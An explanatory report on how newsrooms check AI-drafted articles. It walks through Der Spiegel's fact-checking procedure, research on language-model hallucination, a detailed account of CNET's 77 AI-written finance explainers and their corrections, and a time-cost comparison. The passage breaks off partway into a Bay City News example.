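# Human review of AI-drafted articles: the CNET error record and what it says about checking AI output

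## How an article is checked before publication, and what changes when a model writes the draft

Human review of AI-drafted articles means that a person checks, corrects and approves a language model's text before a publisher releases it. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) audited 250,000 articles and classed roughly 9% of recent ones as partly or wholly AI-generated. Newsrooms that use AI drafts usually promise human oversight, but they do not always keep that promise. CNET, a technology site, vouched for the fact-checking of its AI articles and then had to retract or substantially fix many of them (Poynter, 2023).

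How much a promise of human review is worth depends on what the reviewer actually did. Newsrooms check articles in several ways, and outsiders tend to call all of them "review".

### Four jobs that share one name

The first check is line editing, in which an editor works through the draft with the writer, reorders and cuts it, and questions whatever looks wrong. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) describes editors who challenge doubtful claims and look for gaps in the sourcing or logic but do not check every fact.

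A fact-checker goes through the article line by line, comparing each factual statement with the material behind it and sometimes interviewing the sources again. Ideally, the checker had no part in reporting or shaping the story. Copy editors mostly correct grammar and spelling and apply house style, though they may also confirm names, titles and dates. Final approval, the decision to publish, can take as little as a minute because whoever gives it relies on the people who handled the text earlier.

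Newsrooms with their own checkers fact-check an article after the writer and editor have agreed on a draft and before it goes to the copy desk. *Kim Cross's guide to working with fact-checkers* (2025) puts that period at a week or two. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the checker proposes changes and gives reasons, the story's editors decide which to make, and the draft then usually goes to the lawyers and the copy desk.

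Many newsrooms have no dedicated fact-checker. At newspapers, reporters have traditionally been responsible for the facts, with editors and a copy desk catching some errors, and GIJN describes full-time checkers as rare now that budgets have shrunk. When Borel and colleagues surveyed outlets that cover science, 34% assigned fact-checking to designated checkers, 15% to copy editors, and the rest to some combination of journalists and editors. "An editor reviewed this article" may therefore truthfully describe any of the four jobs, only one of which involves testing every claim.

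### A claim-by-claim check at Der Spiegel

The German news magazine Der Spiegel has one of the best-documented procedures for checking articles. Its documentation department grew out of a box of newspaper clippings in 1947 and came to employ roughly 70 people, many with doctorates, in sections that mirror the news desks. The department's head, Hauke Janssen, sets out its main rules in *Organizing the newsroom for better and accurate investigative reporting*. Checking begins when the edited page proof reaches the section that specializes in the subject.

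The checker first underlines every verifiable claim. For example, the invented sentence "The clinic, which opened in 2011, treated 4,200 patients last year, up 12 percent from 3,900" contains four: the opening year, the two patient counts and the percentage. The checker later gives each claim a standard mark for correct, incorrect or not verifiable.

The checker next examines the source of each claim, starting with the writer's own research material and then looking for other, if possible more accurate, sources. Checkers prefer original documents, so they get the full study instead of the press release and a company's financial accounts instead of a summary. A claim counts as verified only once a reliable source or an expert has confirmed it.

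A checker has to test the arithmetic behind a number as well as its source. In its teaching material, NC State University warns editors not to assume that reporters are good at maths. In the clinic sentence, the rise is 300 divided by 3,900, or 7.7%, so the 12% is inconsistent with the other two figures. The checker has to go back to the clinic's records to find out which of the three is wrong. A cruder test is whether a figure is plausible. In a handout for editors, Ward gives the example of asking whether a company really made a profit of $50 billion or whether the figure should be $50 million.

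Quotations must be accurate in wording and context, and each person named must hold the office the article gives them. Checkers therefore ask writers for recordings and transcripts and, as Cross describes, telephone the sources.

Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to underline. Der Spiegel requires a fact to be correct both on its own and in context. *Tracking Changes* (2026), the journal of ACES, an American editors' society, gives an example of a number that had a source but lacked context. Google's AI overview gave 10% to 25% as the amount of sugar a baker can leave out of a cake without affecting its texture, but in the baking article it linked to, the answer depended on the type of cake. A checker who looked only for a source would have found one and approved the number.

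Janssen lists no separate step for copied wording, but a checker who has the sources open beside the draft can notice a sentence that follows one of them too closely, and can search for distinctive phrases elsewhere.

Finally, the checker must tell the writer about every contradiction and every claim that nobody could verify. The writer can refuse a correction, which the checker then marks as not accepted, but the two keep talking until they agree on a final version. The checker then goes over the corrections again, along with anything else that changed in the meantime. This second check is easy to skip. Karen Yin, who has trained teams of editors, writes in the ACES journal that errors mostly come from too much trust, including trust that someone has typed in the corrections properly.

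A 2008 University of Hamburg thesis counted 1,153 corrections by Der Spiegel's fact-checking department in a single issue. Leaving out spelling and style, there were 449 mistakes and 400 imprecise passages. Professional reporters had written the copy and an editor had already reviewed it, which suggests that line editing catches little. The count doesn't include errors the checkers missed, and they have missed a lot at least once. In late 2018 it emerged that a star reporter, Claas Relotius, had fabricated stories for the magazine. Swissinfo's *How a media industry under pressure does verification* quotes the magazine's admission of "insufficiently rigorous adherence to journalistic standards". The department also doesn't fully check every article because the daily output is too large, according to the Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel*, and it has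 been testing AI for the routine part of the work.

### Templates and free text

Well before chatbots existed, newsrooms automated some articles with templates, which need a different kind of check. A journalist writes the sentences once with gaps, and software fills the gaps from a table of company earnings, match results or local statistics. Britain's Press Association produced 50,000 local stories in three months this way, according to *AI-powered journalism*, an article in the trade press. When such a story is wrong, the fault is in the data or the template. Bad football scores once gave the Swedish company United Robots bad headlines. An editor can test the template thoroughly once, then monitor the data.

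Free text generation has no fixed sentences to test. The same article describes Monok, a Swedish service that condensed existing news stories into new ones. Its software changed "7 years-old" to "70 years-old" and described a Palestinian student at Harvard as Greek. Human editors caught both errors before publication. They could not have found them by checking the previous hundred articles, so each article needs its own check. This is true even when the output looks like template copy, because a chatbot writing an ordinary earnings report may alter a figure that a template would have copied unchanged.

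### Where a model's errors come from and what they look like

A language model learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which, then writes by adding a likely word or fragment of a word at a time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this process produces both clean prose and false facts. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that appear throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday doesn't follow a pattern. If the model has not learned the date, hundreds of others fit the sentence just as well.

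Kalai and colleagues estimate that, for a model fresh from its first stage of training, the error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce errors, but most of the tests that developers use give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always answers will outscore one that declines to answer when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

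*PhantomBench* (2026), a test built from concepts that do not exist, describes it as well established that models fabricate more about things that are rare in their training text. A draft about a town treasurer is therefore riskier than one about a prime minister. Newer models still have this problem. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages mentioned by five models did not exist, depending on the model. The best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024, and the other four did worse. Software packages are not news, and stronger models have come out since, but a registry shows whether a package is real.

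A checker most needs to know how these errors differ from a reporter's. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. In 49, the writer had made a characteristically human slip, such as writing two tons for 20,000 tons, a barrel for a gallon, or the wrong written character for a name that sounds the same. They found only one such case among 620 false answers from language models. The models mostly substituted another name of the same type, such as a different former prime minister, or another number with the same number of digits. More than half of those answers came from a collection whose makers had induced the errors on purpose, and Monok's 70-year-old is a clear counterexample, so the contrast is probably less sharp than one case in 620 suggests. But if the contrast holds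 even roughly, the billion-or-million test is much less useful on an AI draft, because the wrong figure looks about as plausible as the right one.

Giving the model documents to work from again changes the kinds of errors it makes. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, put questions about the legal fight over TikTok to three AI tools that could draw on a collection of news articles, court papers and studies. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. Several of these statements were invented quotations, but few involved wrong names or figures. More often, a tool stated a senator's opinion as fact or described a document's purpose or audience with no basis in the text. One person coded all the answers, which covered a single topic, so the rates are rough. Even so, someone who checks only names, dates and numbers would pass most of these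 sentences.

Such errors tend to appear in text that is otherwise fine. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with the errors marked, found many otherwise plausible responses with one short factual mistake. But errors can also cluster in some answers. Hagar and colleagues found that most answers had no errors, while the faulty ones from Google's Gemini averaged four each. A checker who samples a few paragraphs from each article could easily miss a single mistake, and sampling only a few articles could miss one with several errors.

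AI drafts also leave out facts. *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) compared AI and human summaries of local council meetings. The chatbots' 500-word summaries contained about half the facts in the human ones, although most of the tools beat the human writers at 200 words.

AI drafts can also carry over other people's reporting. *Breaking News* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) identified journalists from two small news outlets in a public collection of chatbot conversations. Articles from other news organisations made up 18% of the material these journalists gave the model. One user asked for a rewrite and added, "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them". An editor who sees only the resulting draft has no reason to suspect that it uses another outlet's reporting.

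### The missing source trail

A source trail is the set of notes, links, documents and contacts that lets a checker trace each claim to its source. GIJN advises reporters to build it as they write, with a footnote after each sentence or a spreadsheet that lists a link, file name or audio timecode beside every statement. When an editor asks how the reporter knows something, the reporter can then open the file. The file may be false, as the Relotius case suggests, but a reporter who fakes one does so knowingly and risks their career.

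A draft that a model wrote from its training alone comes with no file of sources. Asking the model for its sources produces more generated text, which also needs checking. The error types in HalluTruthQA-4K include claims tied to the wrong citation and statements credited to an authority that does not support them. Gerri Berendzen, who teaches editing at the University of Kansas, writes in the ACES journal that a 20-minute search failed to find the name of a dean from the late 1960s. A chatbot supplied a name, but the university's archives eventually showed that it was wrong, and the chatbot had saved no time.

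Questioning the model further does not help much either. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *How Journalists Can Make AI Work for Them*, Stephen Adler, a former editor of BusinessWeek, likens a chatbot to an erratic human source, except that nobody can hold it accountable. When he asked ChatGPT to critique a draft that quoted Pope Leo XIV, the reply was that no such pope had existed. After Adler objected, the next reply suggested readers might think he had planted a false pope as a test.

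Some AI drafts can be traced to their sources. A reporter who gives a model her own notes can check the draft against them, and some tools attach a citation to each statement. In the TikTok test, the tool that did this, Google's NotebookLM, made unsupported statements in 13% of its answers, compared with 40% for the other two. The tools also differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

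When an AI draft comes without a record of the research behind it, a checker following Der Spiegel's procedure has no material to start from and must find a source for every claim. This is one reason checking an AI draft can take longer than writing the article. The checker also has no author with whom to settle any remaining doubts.

### Real review and nominal sign-off

Real review here means that a person checks the draft's claims against sources and has the time, knowledge and authority to change or reject the draft. Sign-off is nominal when a named or implied person records approval without a check that could have found the errors.

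Der Spiegel's rules show what the three conditions look like in practice. For knowledge, the magazine uses specialist checkers and sends complicated passages to a second section that knows the subject better. Time is the first condition to fail, so the rules include a short list of things to check when the deadline is close: dates, names and offices, quotations, the quality of the sources, and whether the text contradicts itself. The checker's authority is limited because the writer can reject a correction. But the objection is marked on the proof in red ink, and the article does not go ahead until the two have dealt with it. If writers could ignore objections, errors the checker had found could still be printed.

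Reviewers can meet all three conditions and still approve machine text too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An article with only a nominal sign-off may still happen to be correct. The two terms describe the check and what it could have found, regardless of whether the article ends up correct.

They are also the ends of a scale, and most editorial work falls between them. A copy editor may do a real check, but only of names and dates. Der Spiegel's short list is less thorough than its full procedure. The two outlets that Brigham and colleagues studied seem to fall near the nominal end. Typically, about 62% of the model's wording survived in the same order in the published article, and most articles appeared within a day or so of the chatbot session. But an accurate draft needs few changes, and the chat logs do not show what the journalists looked up before they published.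 A marked-up proof like those Der Spiegel's checkers produce would have shown how thoroughly the journalists checked the draft.

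## CNET's AI-drafted articles and their errors

CNET produced 77 finance explainers with an AI tool between November 2022 and January 2023. The public has CNET's promise that an editor had fact-checked each one, its later account of what was wrong with them, and news reports that rely partly on leaks and unnamed staff. These sources contain a good deal of information about the errors but much less about the review that missed them, and no copy showing an editor's marks has surfaced.

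### Red Ventures and its tool

Red Ventures, a marketing company with private-equity backing, bought CNET from CBS in 2020 for $500 million. The Verge described its business in January 2023 as publishing pages that rank high in Google searches for financial products. The pages carry affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission if a reader clicks through and signs up. Sites that follow the affiliate trade estimated the commission on a new credit card at about $250, and The New York Times had put it as high as $900. One of the AI-drafted explainers, "Can You Buy a Gift Card With a Credit Card?", answered a question people type into Google and also offered them a credit card.

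A page like this can earn money even with a wrong paragraph, as long as it ranks and readers click. The company still had a commercial reason to care about quality, because Google could rank its pages lower. In *Leaked Messages Show How CNET's Parent Company Really Sees AI-Generated Content*, Christian quotes the head of search optimization at Red Ventures worrying about this after the story broke, and the head of AI content for the company's education sites boasting that the AI cost "less than a penny for 750 words". At that price, nearly all the cost of an article is the time people spend on it.

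CNET had already automated some of its finance copy. A former employee told The Verge that a program called Wordsmith, which staff nicknamed "Mortgotron", had been used for mortgage stories for at least a year and a half. CNET's leadership said the older software inserted current figures into mortgage-rate stories. That makes it a template system, whereas the tool behind the explainers generated free text.

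Lance Davis, a Red Ventures vice president, explained the newer tool to staff on a call in January 2023. According to his description in Sato's *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy*, an editor chose websites, or sections of them, for the tool to draw on, and could combine the generated text with their own writing or reporting. Another executive declined to tell staff what data the model had been trained on. CNET described the engine as its own and "not ChatGPT", while Christian reports that the software came from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Both can be true, since a company can build its own tool on someone else's model.

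### The October 2022 meeting

Red Ventures had been building its AI drafting tool for months when it held a meeting of several departments in October 2022. The Verge's *CNET pushed reporters to be more favorable to advertisers, staffers say* describes the test results that executives presented there. The tool always drafted faster than human writers, but editing its drafts took much longer than editing a staff writer's copy. It tended to produce plausible but false sentences, and it copied wording from its training texts. CNET began publishing the tool's articles the next month.

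The Verge quotes an unnamed attendee as saying, "They were well aware of the fact that the AI plagiarized and hallucinated." Red Ventures ignored the outlet's written questions, and CNET did not respond when Futurism, a science and technology news site, asked about the report. The account therefore has no on-the-record confirmation, but neither company seems to have disputed it.

Nobody published figures for the editing time, so "much longer" might mean twenty minutes instead of ten, or three hours instead of one. The Verge also doesn't report how many drafts or editors the company tested. Drafting had become faster and editing slower, so the total time could have risen or fallen. The finding therefore doesn't show that the savings never materialized, which is what Techdirt's *CNET Insiders Say Tech Outlet Softened Coverage To Please Advertisers* concluded.

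If The Verge's account is right, Red Ventures knew before launch that the drafts would contain errors that were hard to spot, and that editing them properly would take more time than editors were used to spending.

### The launch and the promise of a check

The first explainer, "What Is a Credit Card Charge-Off?", appeared on November 11, 2022, according to Engadget's *CNET's new guidelines for AI journalism met with union pushback* (2023). The byline was "CNET Money Staff". Readers who hovered over it saw a short notice, which The Shortcut's *CNET used AI to write articles for a year and a half* reproduces. The notice said that "automation technology" had produced the article and that an editor had "thoroughly edited and fact-checked" it.

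CNET published dozens of these articles over the next two months, and they drew little attention. Pixel Envy's *Titles Owned by Red Ventures Are Publishing Articles Generated by AI* recounts that Gael Breton, an online marketer, pointed them out on Twitter in January 2023 and that Futurism then reported on them. CNET then reworded the notice. According to the version that Boing Boing (2023) quoted on January 13, an AI engine had "assisted" with the article and the editorial staff had "reviewed, fact-checked and edited" it. CNET also removed the word "Staff" from the byline, as TheWrap's *CNET Removes the Word 'Staff' From Bylines of Dozens of AI-Generated Stories* reported, and later made the notice visible without a mouse.

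CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, made the most specific promise. In her public note, *CNET Is Experimenting With an AI Assist*, she wrote that every article on the site was "reviewed, fact-checked and edited by an editor with topical expertise" before publication.

Guglielmo made the same promise about everything CNET published, which she said amounted to thousands of new and updated stories a month. Even Der Spiegel doesn't fully check everything it publishes. By "fact-checked", CNET almost certainly meant something less thorough than comparing every line with its sources.

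Accounts of how editors worked with the drafts differ. In *CNET Is Testing an AI Engine*, published on January 25, CNET (2023) said that editors first generated an outline, then expanded, added to and edited the AI draft. *CNET Pauses Its Practice of Writing News Articles With AI* reports that editors either ran the tool's output in full or wove parts of it into their own text. Current and former staff told The Verge that few people outside the small CNET Money team knew how the tool or the human workflow around it operated, and that they sometimes couldn't tell which articles a machine had written.

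### Checking the compound-interest explainer

Guglielmo's note named two articles, including "What Is Compound Interest?" Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) identified three mistakes in that article. According to Futurism, CNET published it on the same day as the note, when its editors had good reason to be careful.

The first mistake was in an example about a savings account. For a deposit of $10,000 at 3% interest, compounding annually, the text was "you'll earn $10,300 at the end of the first year". The explainer had just given the standard formula, which in ordinary notation is

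balance = deposit × (1 + rate ÷ n)^(n × years)

where n is the number of times a year the bank adds interest. With one compounding a year, the balance after a year is $10,000 × 1.03, or $10,300. The saver already had $10,000 of that, so the account has earned $300.

An editor who put the numbers into the article's own formula would have got $10,300 and might well have approved the sentence. The arithmetic is right, but the word "earn" is wrong. To catch the error, the editor had to ask what the $10,300 represented, or simply whether a savings account can pay 103% a year. AI errors often look plausible, but a copy editor's usual plausibility check would have caught this one.

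The explainer repeated the mistake in a second example. Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction* reproduces CNET's correction, which gives the correct interest for that example as $304.53, the amount $10,000 earns in a year at 3% compounded daily.

The next mistake was more serious for anyone about to borrow. On a $25,000 car loan at 4%, the explainer read, "you'll pay a flat $1,000 in interest per year". Again the multiplication is right, but a car buyer normally repays part of the loan every month and owes interest only on what is left. The $1,000 would be correct for someone who repaid nothing until the end of the year.

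CNET's correction gives the term of the loan as five years, which is enough to work out the real cost. The monthly rate is 4% divided by 12, or one third of one percent, and there are 60 payments. The standard formula for a loan with equal payments is

payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−60)

where r is the monthly rate. It gives $460.41 a month. In the first month the interest is $83.33, and the other $377.08 reduces the debt to $24,622.92. In the second month the interest is therefore slightly lower, at $82.08, and it keeps falling until the last payment. Adding up the months gives these totals:

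| Year of the loan | Interest according to the explainer | Interest actually due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $916 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $728 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $533 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $330 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $118 |
| Total | $5,000 | $2,625 |

The explainer's rule gives a figure nearly twice the actual interest on the loan. As Futurism pointed out, paying the loan down faster reduces the interest, which the rule hides from borrowers.

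Futurism's third example concerned certificates of deposit, or CDs, savings products that pay interest over a fixed term and discourage early withdrawal. According to the explainer, a one-year CD "only compounds once". Checking a couple of banks' terms would have exposed this error, but no calculation would have. Futurism linked to a one-year CD from Chase that compounded daily and one from Capital One that compounded monthly.

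When Futurism asked about the three mistakes, CNET's staff corrected them and found a fourth. It was a confusion of the annual percentage rate, which leaves out compounding, with the annual percentage yield, which includes it. At 3% compounded daily, the yield is about 3.05%. CNET evidently had someone who could spot a fairly technical error. Errors are easier to find in a text already known to be faulty, but an editor with the same kind of knowledge had supposedly reviewed the explainer at most a few days earlier.

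Anyone with a loan calculator and a bank's website could have done all of these checks in a few minutes. CNET's fullest description of the original review, published on January 25, mentions outlining, expanding, adding and editing, along with a plagiarism checker. It doesn't mention a separate step for comparing the claims with sources. A short public note may have left things out, but a line edit would fit the evidence well. An editor reading for clarity would have found tidy paragraphs, a correct formula and examples whose sums came out right.

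### Copied wording

Some passages in the explainers also closely resembled older articles, which a reader would be unlikely to notice. Futurism's *CNET's AI Journalist Appears to Have Committed Extensive Plagiarism* (2023) compared these passages with articles from Forbes Advisor, The Balance, Investopedia and CNET's sister site Bankrate. In an explainer on overdraft fees, the heading "How to avoid overdraft and NSF fees" matched one in Forbes Advisor except for capitalization. In the sentence below it, "the norm" had become "a common consequence" and "several tools" had become "a few steps". A sentence about becoming an authorized user of someone else's credit card followed Bankrate's almost word for word.

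Jeff Schatten, a professor at Washington and Lee University who studies misconduct with AI, reviewed the examples and told Futurism that they "clearly" amounted to plagiarism. Some of the resemblances are weaker evidence than others, because there are only so many ways to define overdraft protection in one sentence, and two writers could arrive at similar headings independently. The case for plagiarism rests on the number of resemblances. Futurism found that in some explainers nearly every sentence seemed to have a counterpart elsewhere.

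CNET explained that in "a handful of stories", either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed sentences that closely resembled the original. Futurism's *News Site Admits AI Journalist Plagiarized and Made Stuff Up* (2023) took this as blaming the editor, although CNET also blamed the software. If editors skipped or misused the checker, the review was incomplete, but if they ran it and it found nothing, they had done what their employer asked with a tool that couldn't detect the copying. Software that looks for matching strings of words can easily miss a sentence in which every third word has been replaced with a synonym. CNET didn't say how many articles involved each failure.

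### The pause, the audit and the restart

After the compound-interest correction, CNET put a notice on almost all the AI-drafted articles saying it was reviewing them for accuracy. On Friday, January 20, its leaders told staff on a call that they were pausing the tool "for now". Bankrate and CreditCards.com, two other Red Ventures sites, stopped as well. Guglielmo objected to the suggestion that CNET had hidden what it was doing. "We didn't do it in secret," she said. "We did it quietly."

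Five days later, CNET published the results of its audit, a second check of articles already approved and released. The CNET Money team reviewed all 77 articles, about 1% of what the site published in the period. It reported that "a small number" needed substantial correction and that several had minor issues such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or language that senior editors considered vague.

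CNET's note used the words "small number" and "several" but gave no total. The Verge's *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories* reported that 41 of the 77 articles now carried corrections, probably far more than a reader would have guessed from the note alone. Some corrections concerned originality, and one read, "We've replaced phrases that were not entirely original."

Within weeks, Red Ventures was preparing to publish AI-generated articles again. Harrison Dupré's *CNET's Owner Preparing to Restart Publishing AI-Generated Content* describes leaked audio from an internal meeting in which managers went through the changes. They had replaced the plagiarism checker and planned to have the tool add its sources' web addresses to each draft. Davis promised an "expert review board" to fact-check every AI-generated article and said he would do a final review himself. The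 tool would also score each text for how human it seemed, partly so that nobody would tag it as AI content.

Some of these plans suggest what had been missing. If adding source links was an improvement, the earlier drafts probably reached editors without them. The tool had drawn on websites that an editor selected, so it could in principle have provided the links. As Harrison Dupré points out, CNET had already promised readers that editors with relevant knowledge were checking the articles, which makes it odd to announce a board of experts as something new.

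The restart was narrower than the meeting had suggested. In June 2023 CNET published a policy that ruled out using AI to write full stories, and it named the tool RAMP, for Responsible AI Machine Partner. Staff writers rewrote the old explainers under their own and an editor's names, and an editors' note said that an AI engine had assisted with an earlier version. The policy (CNET, 2023) gives one example of later use, a guide to internet providers in Bismarck, North Dakota. RAMP gathered speeds and prices from a company database, and a staff writer checked the draft and added to it. By July 2024 CNET had updated the page to say that it was no longer actively publishing new work with a RAMP byline.

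### What 41 corrected articles can show

CNET said an editor had fact-checked every AI-drafted article, but it later judged that 41 of the 77 (53%) needed correcting. The figure is damaging to CNET's promise, but it is a much weaker measure of how well people check AI drafts.

The figure of 41 is the number of corrected articles, so the compound-interest explainer with its five listed corrections counts the same as an article with an incomplete company name. Nobody published a breakdown by type or severity. Some corrections dealt with copied phrases or vague wording, so the number of articles with an outright factual error could be well under 41. It could also be higher, because the team that audited the articles had also published them and may have missed errors a second time.

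The corrections also don't show whether a person or the model made each mistake. Editors had outlined, expanded and added to the drafts, and a person typing can transpose two digits as easily as a model can produce a wrong number. In the Nikkei study by Iwamoto and colleagues, similar slips were typical of human writers. CNET itself spoke of preventing "both human and AI errors".

CNET's drafts are not public, which is the largest gap in the record. The audit dealt only with escaped errors, meaning those that were in the draft and remained after review. Without the drafts, it is not possible to calculate the catch rate, the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer finds. Suppose an explainer was published with one error. The editor caught nothing if the draft contained only that error, but caught 95% of the errors if it contained twenty. The 41 corrections are compatible with either a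 low or a high catch rate.

CNET did not audit any human-written articles alongside the AI-drafted ones. A fair comparison would have taken 77 staff-written explainers on similar subjects from the same months and given both sets to checkers who didn't know which was which. Without that comparison, some of the 53% correction rate might have been normal for CNET Money's articles under close inspection.

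Studies of newspapers give a rough idea of how much error is normal. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, ran the largest American study. He sent 4,800 articles from 14 newspapers to the people and institutions that had been their main sources, according to Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006). *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, by Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, reports that sources found factual errors in 48% of the American stories. The Swiss newspaper gave a figure of 61%, but Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that this includes subjective errors. A table of Maier's that Stray reproduces lists eight American studies going back to 1936. The share of stories with errors ranged from 41% to 61%, so Maier's 2005 result was not unusual.

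The 53% figure for CNET's explainers is close to the 48% for ordinary newspapers, but Maier also found that newspapers rarely correct their mistakes. According to Slate, about 69% of 3,600 news sources returned the survey in that study, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers ran corrections on 23 of those stories, less than 2% of the flawed ones and about 1% of all the stories that sources assessed. CNET's correction rate was more than fifty times the rate for all assessed stories.

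Neither comparison is sound. Maier's study counted errors that a story's sources alleged, without verifying them, while CNET's count covers errors that its staff confirmed and chose to correct during a review that the whole industry was watching. Newspapers correct so few errors partly because they seldom look for them, whereas CNET had just checked every AI-drafted article.

The articles also differed in difficulty. A reporter covering a council vote has to get names, quotations and events right by the evening, often from people who disagree. An explainer about compound interest has little deadline pressure, no quotations to get right, and facts that have been in textbooks for centuries, so I would expect it to have a far lower error rate. Even if the two percentages measured the same thing, matching the error rate of daily news would be a poor result for CNET.

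### Why the errors got past the editors

Language models were much less reliable in 2022 than they are now, and a better one would probably not confuse a balance with the interest on it. The tool's weakness explains why the drafts contained errors, but not why the errors were still there after an editor with topical expertise had read them. Red Ventures had reportedly heard about the tool's weaknesses before launch, which was a reason to plan a more careful review.

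The editors may not have known how to check this kind of copy. CNET's remark about the plagiarism checker and the later policy, which promises training for staff who use AI tools, both suggest this. These editors had learned where to look from writers' mistakes, and a confidently written paragraph with correct sums would not have resembled those mistakes. However, no public record shows what training they had before November 2022 or which editors handled which articles.

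Pressure to produce more is harder to assess. A former Red Ventures employee told Christian that the company had "fewer employees expected to produce more content", and The Verge reported layoffs in 2022 that reached the copy teams. Futurism suggested that editors facing a "deluge" of AI explainers might have gone on autopilot, like safety drivers who stop paying attention in self-driving cars. But 77 articles between November 11 and mid-January is about eight a week, which is hardly a deluge for a team unless one or two people handled them all on top of a full workload. None of the reports mentions a quota for AI-drafted articles.

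The timing of the launch looks hasty. Red Ventures had spent months building the tool, but the first CNET explainer appeared at most six weeks after the October meeting, which left little time to fix the copying and false statements or to design a review that targeted them. Starting with 77 short articles on basic subjects was fairly cautious, and it might have worked as a trial if someone had audited the first ten before CNET published the rest.

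These explanations are compatible, and several of them depend on how long an editor spent on each draft. Some reporting supports the claim that Red Ventures knew the drafts needed much more editing, but none shows that it refused to pay for that editing or left its editors to skim. No one has documented how much time the editors had or used, or whether anyone asked for more.

The editors more likely read these drafts quickly, since short checks would have caught the errors. They may instead have spent much longer on the drafts, as they had in the company's tests, but used the time to rewrite clumsy sentences and fill gaps without correcting the $10,300 figure. In that case, more time would not have been enough, and CNET would have needed to change how its editors used it.

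## When checking a draft takes longer than writing one

Red Ventures reportedly knew in October 2022 that its editors spent much longer editing an AI draft than a staff writer's. The tool could still have saved time overall, because no one had to write the drafts. Whether it did depends on four amounts of time. None of them is public for CNET, but other newsrooms and researchers have given figures for some.

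### Which times to compare

Red Ventures compared the editing of an AI draft with the editing of a human draft. Another common comparison makes editors look very slow, because a tool writes an article in seconds and an editor needs half an hour to check it. Both comparisons leave out the time a person takes to write a draft. To find out whether AI saves time, a newsroom has to compare the total time people spend on an article with and without it.

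Let W be the time a person takes to write the article, and H the time an editor takes over that person's copy. D is the time someone spends prompting the tool and waiting for its draft, and A is the time it takes to check and repair the draft. AI saves time only if

D + A < W + H

The AI route is faster only if the extra editing (A − H) takes less time than the tool saves on drafting (W − D). As an invented example, suppose a finance explainer takes a writer three hours and an editor 30 minutes, while prompting the tool takes ten minutes. The human route takes 210 minutes, so the AI route is faster as long as the check takes less than 200 minutes. The editor could spend six times as long on the AI draft as on the human one, and the company would still save 20 minutes.

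Short items leave much less time for extra checking. If a reporter writes a brief in 15 minutes and an editor clears it in five, the total is 20 minutes. If prompting an AI takes five minutes, there is no time saved once checking the draft takes 15 minutes, ten more than the usual edit.

The formula counts everyone's minutes equally, but editors may run out of time first. If editing an article takes an hour instead of 30 minutes, an editor who works eight hours finishes eight articles a day instead of 16. The newsroom may save time overall and still have a backlog of drafts waiting for an editor, which is a good reason to want shorter checks.

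The formula also holds only if the finished articles are equally accurate, since anyone can save time by not checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each get an AI-drafted brief with figures from company filings. One compares the figures with the filings, corrects two of them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 minutes, but whoever finds the two wrong figures will have to do the checking that the analyst skipped.

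Lijo calculates how much time AI saves for each extra error it introduces. In one example, an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but produced about one extra wrong answer in every four tasks, so it saved about 47 minutes per extra wrong answer. It was worth using only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, compared with the 38 minutes it took to do the whole task without AI.

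### Timings from two newsrooms

Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Norway, doesn't currently let AI write its stories, but it does use AI to write a short version of each finished story. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026), the newspaper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, estimates that a reporter needs three to five minutes to write the short version by hand, and between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the AI's. An editor then looks at it for another minute or two. (The newspaper helps fund Trattner's research center.)

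If the editor would spend the same time checking a handwritten version, that time cancels out and AI saves roughly one to five minutes per story. Together, the reporters there publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, so the newsroom would save 15 to 100 minutes a day. If nobody would have checked a handwritten version, a story takes up to four minutes with AI and three to five by hand, so a slow check could use up the saving.

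These are one editor's estimates, and nobody timed the work. Vold thinks about one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing, and the paper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. However, a few seconds is barely enough to read a summary, so the fastest of these checks may be close to a formality.

Bay City News, a San Francisco Bay Area news agency, had a worse experience with a job that sounds just as small. From August to October 2025, its overnight editor, Gabe Agcaoli, used Google's Gemini to write briefs of under 250 words from entries in the agency's events calendar, the Datebook, which staff had already verified. The agency published none of the briefs.

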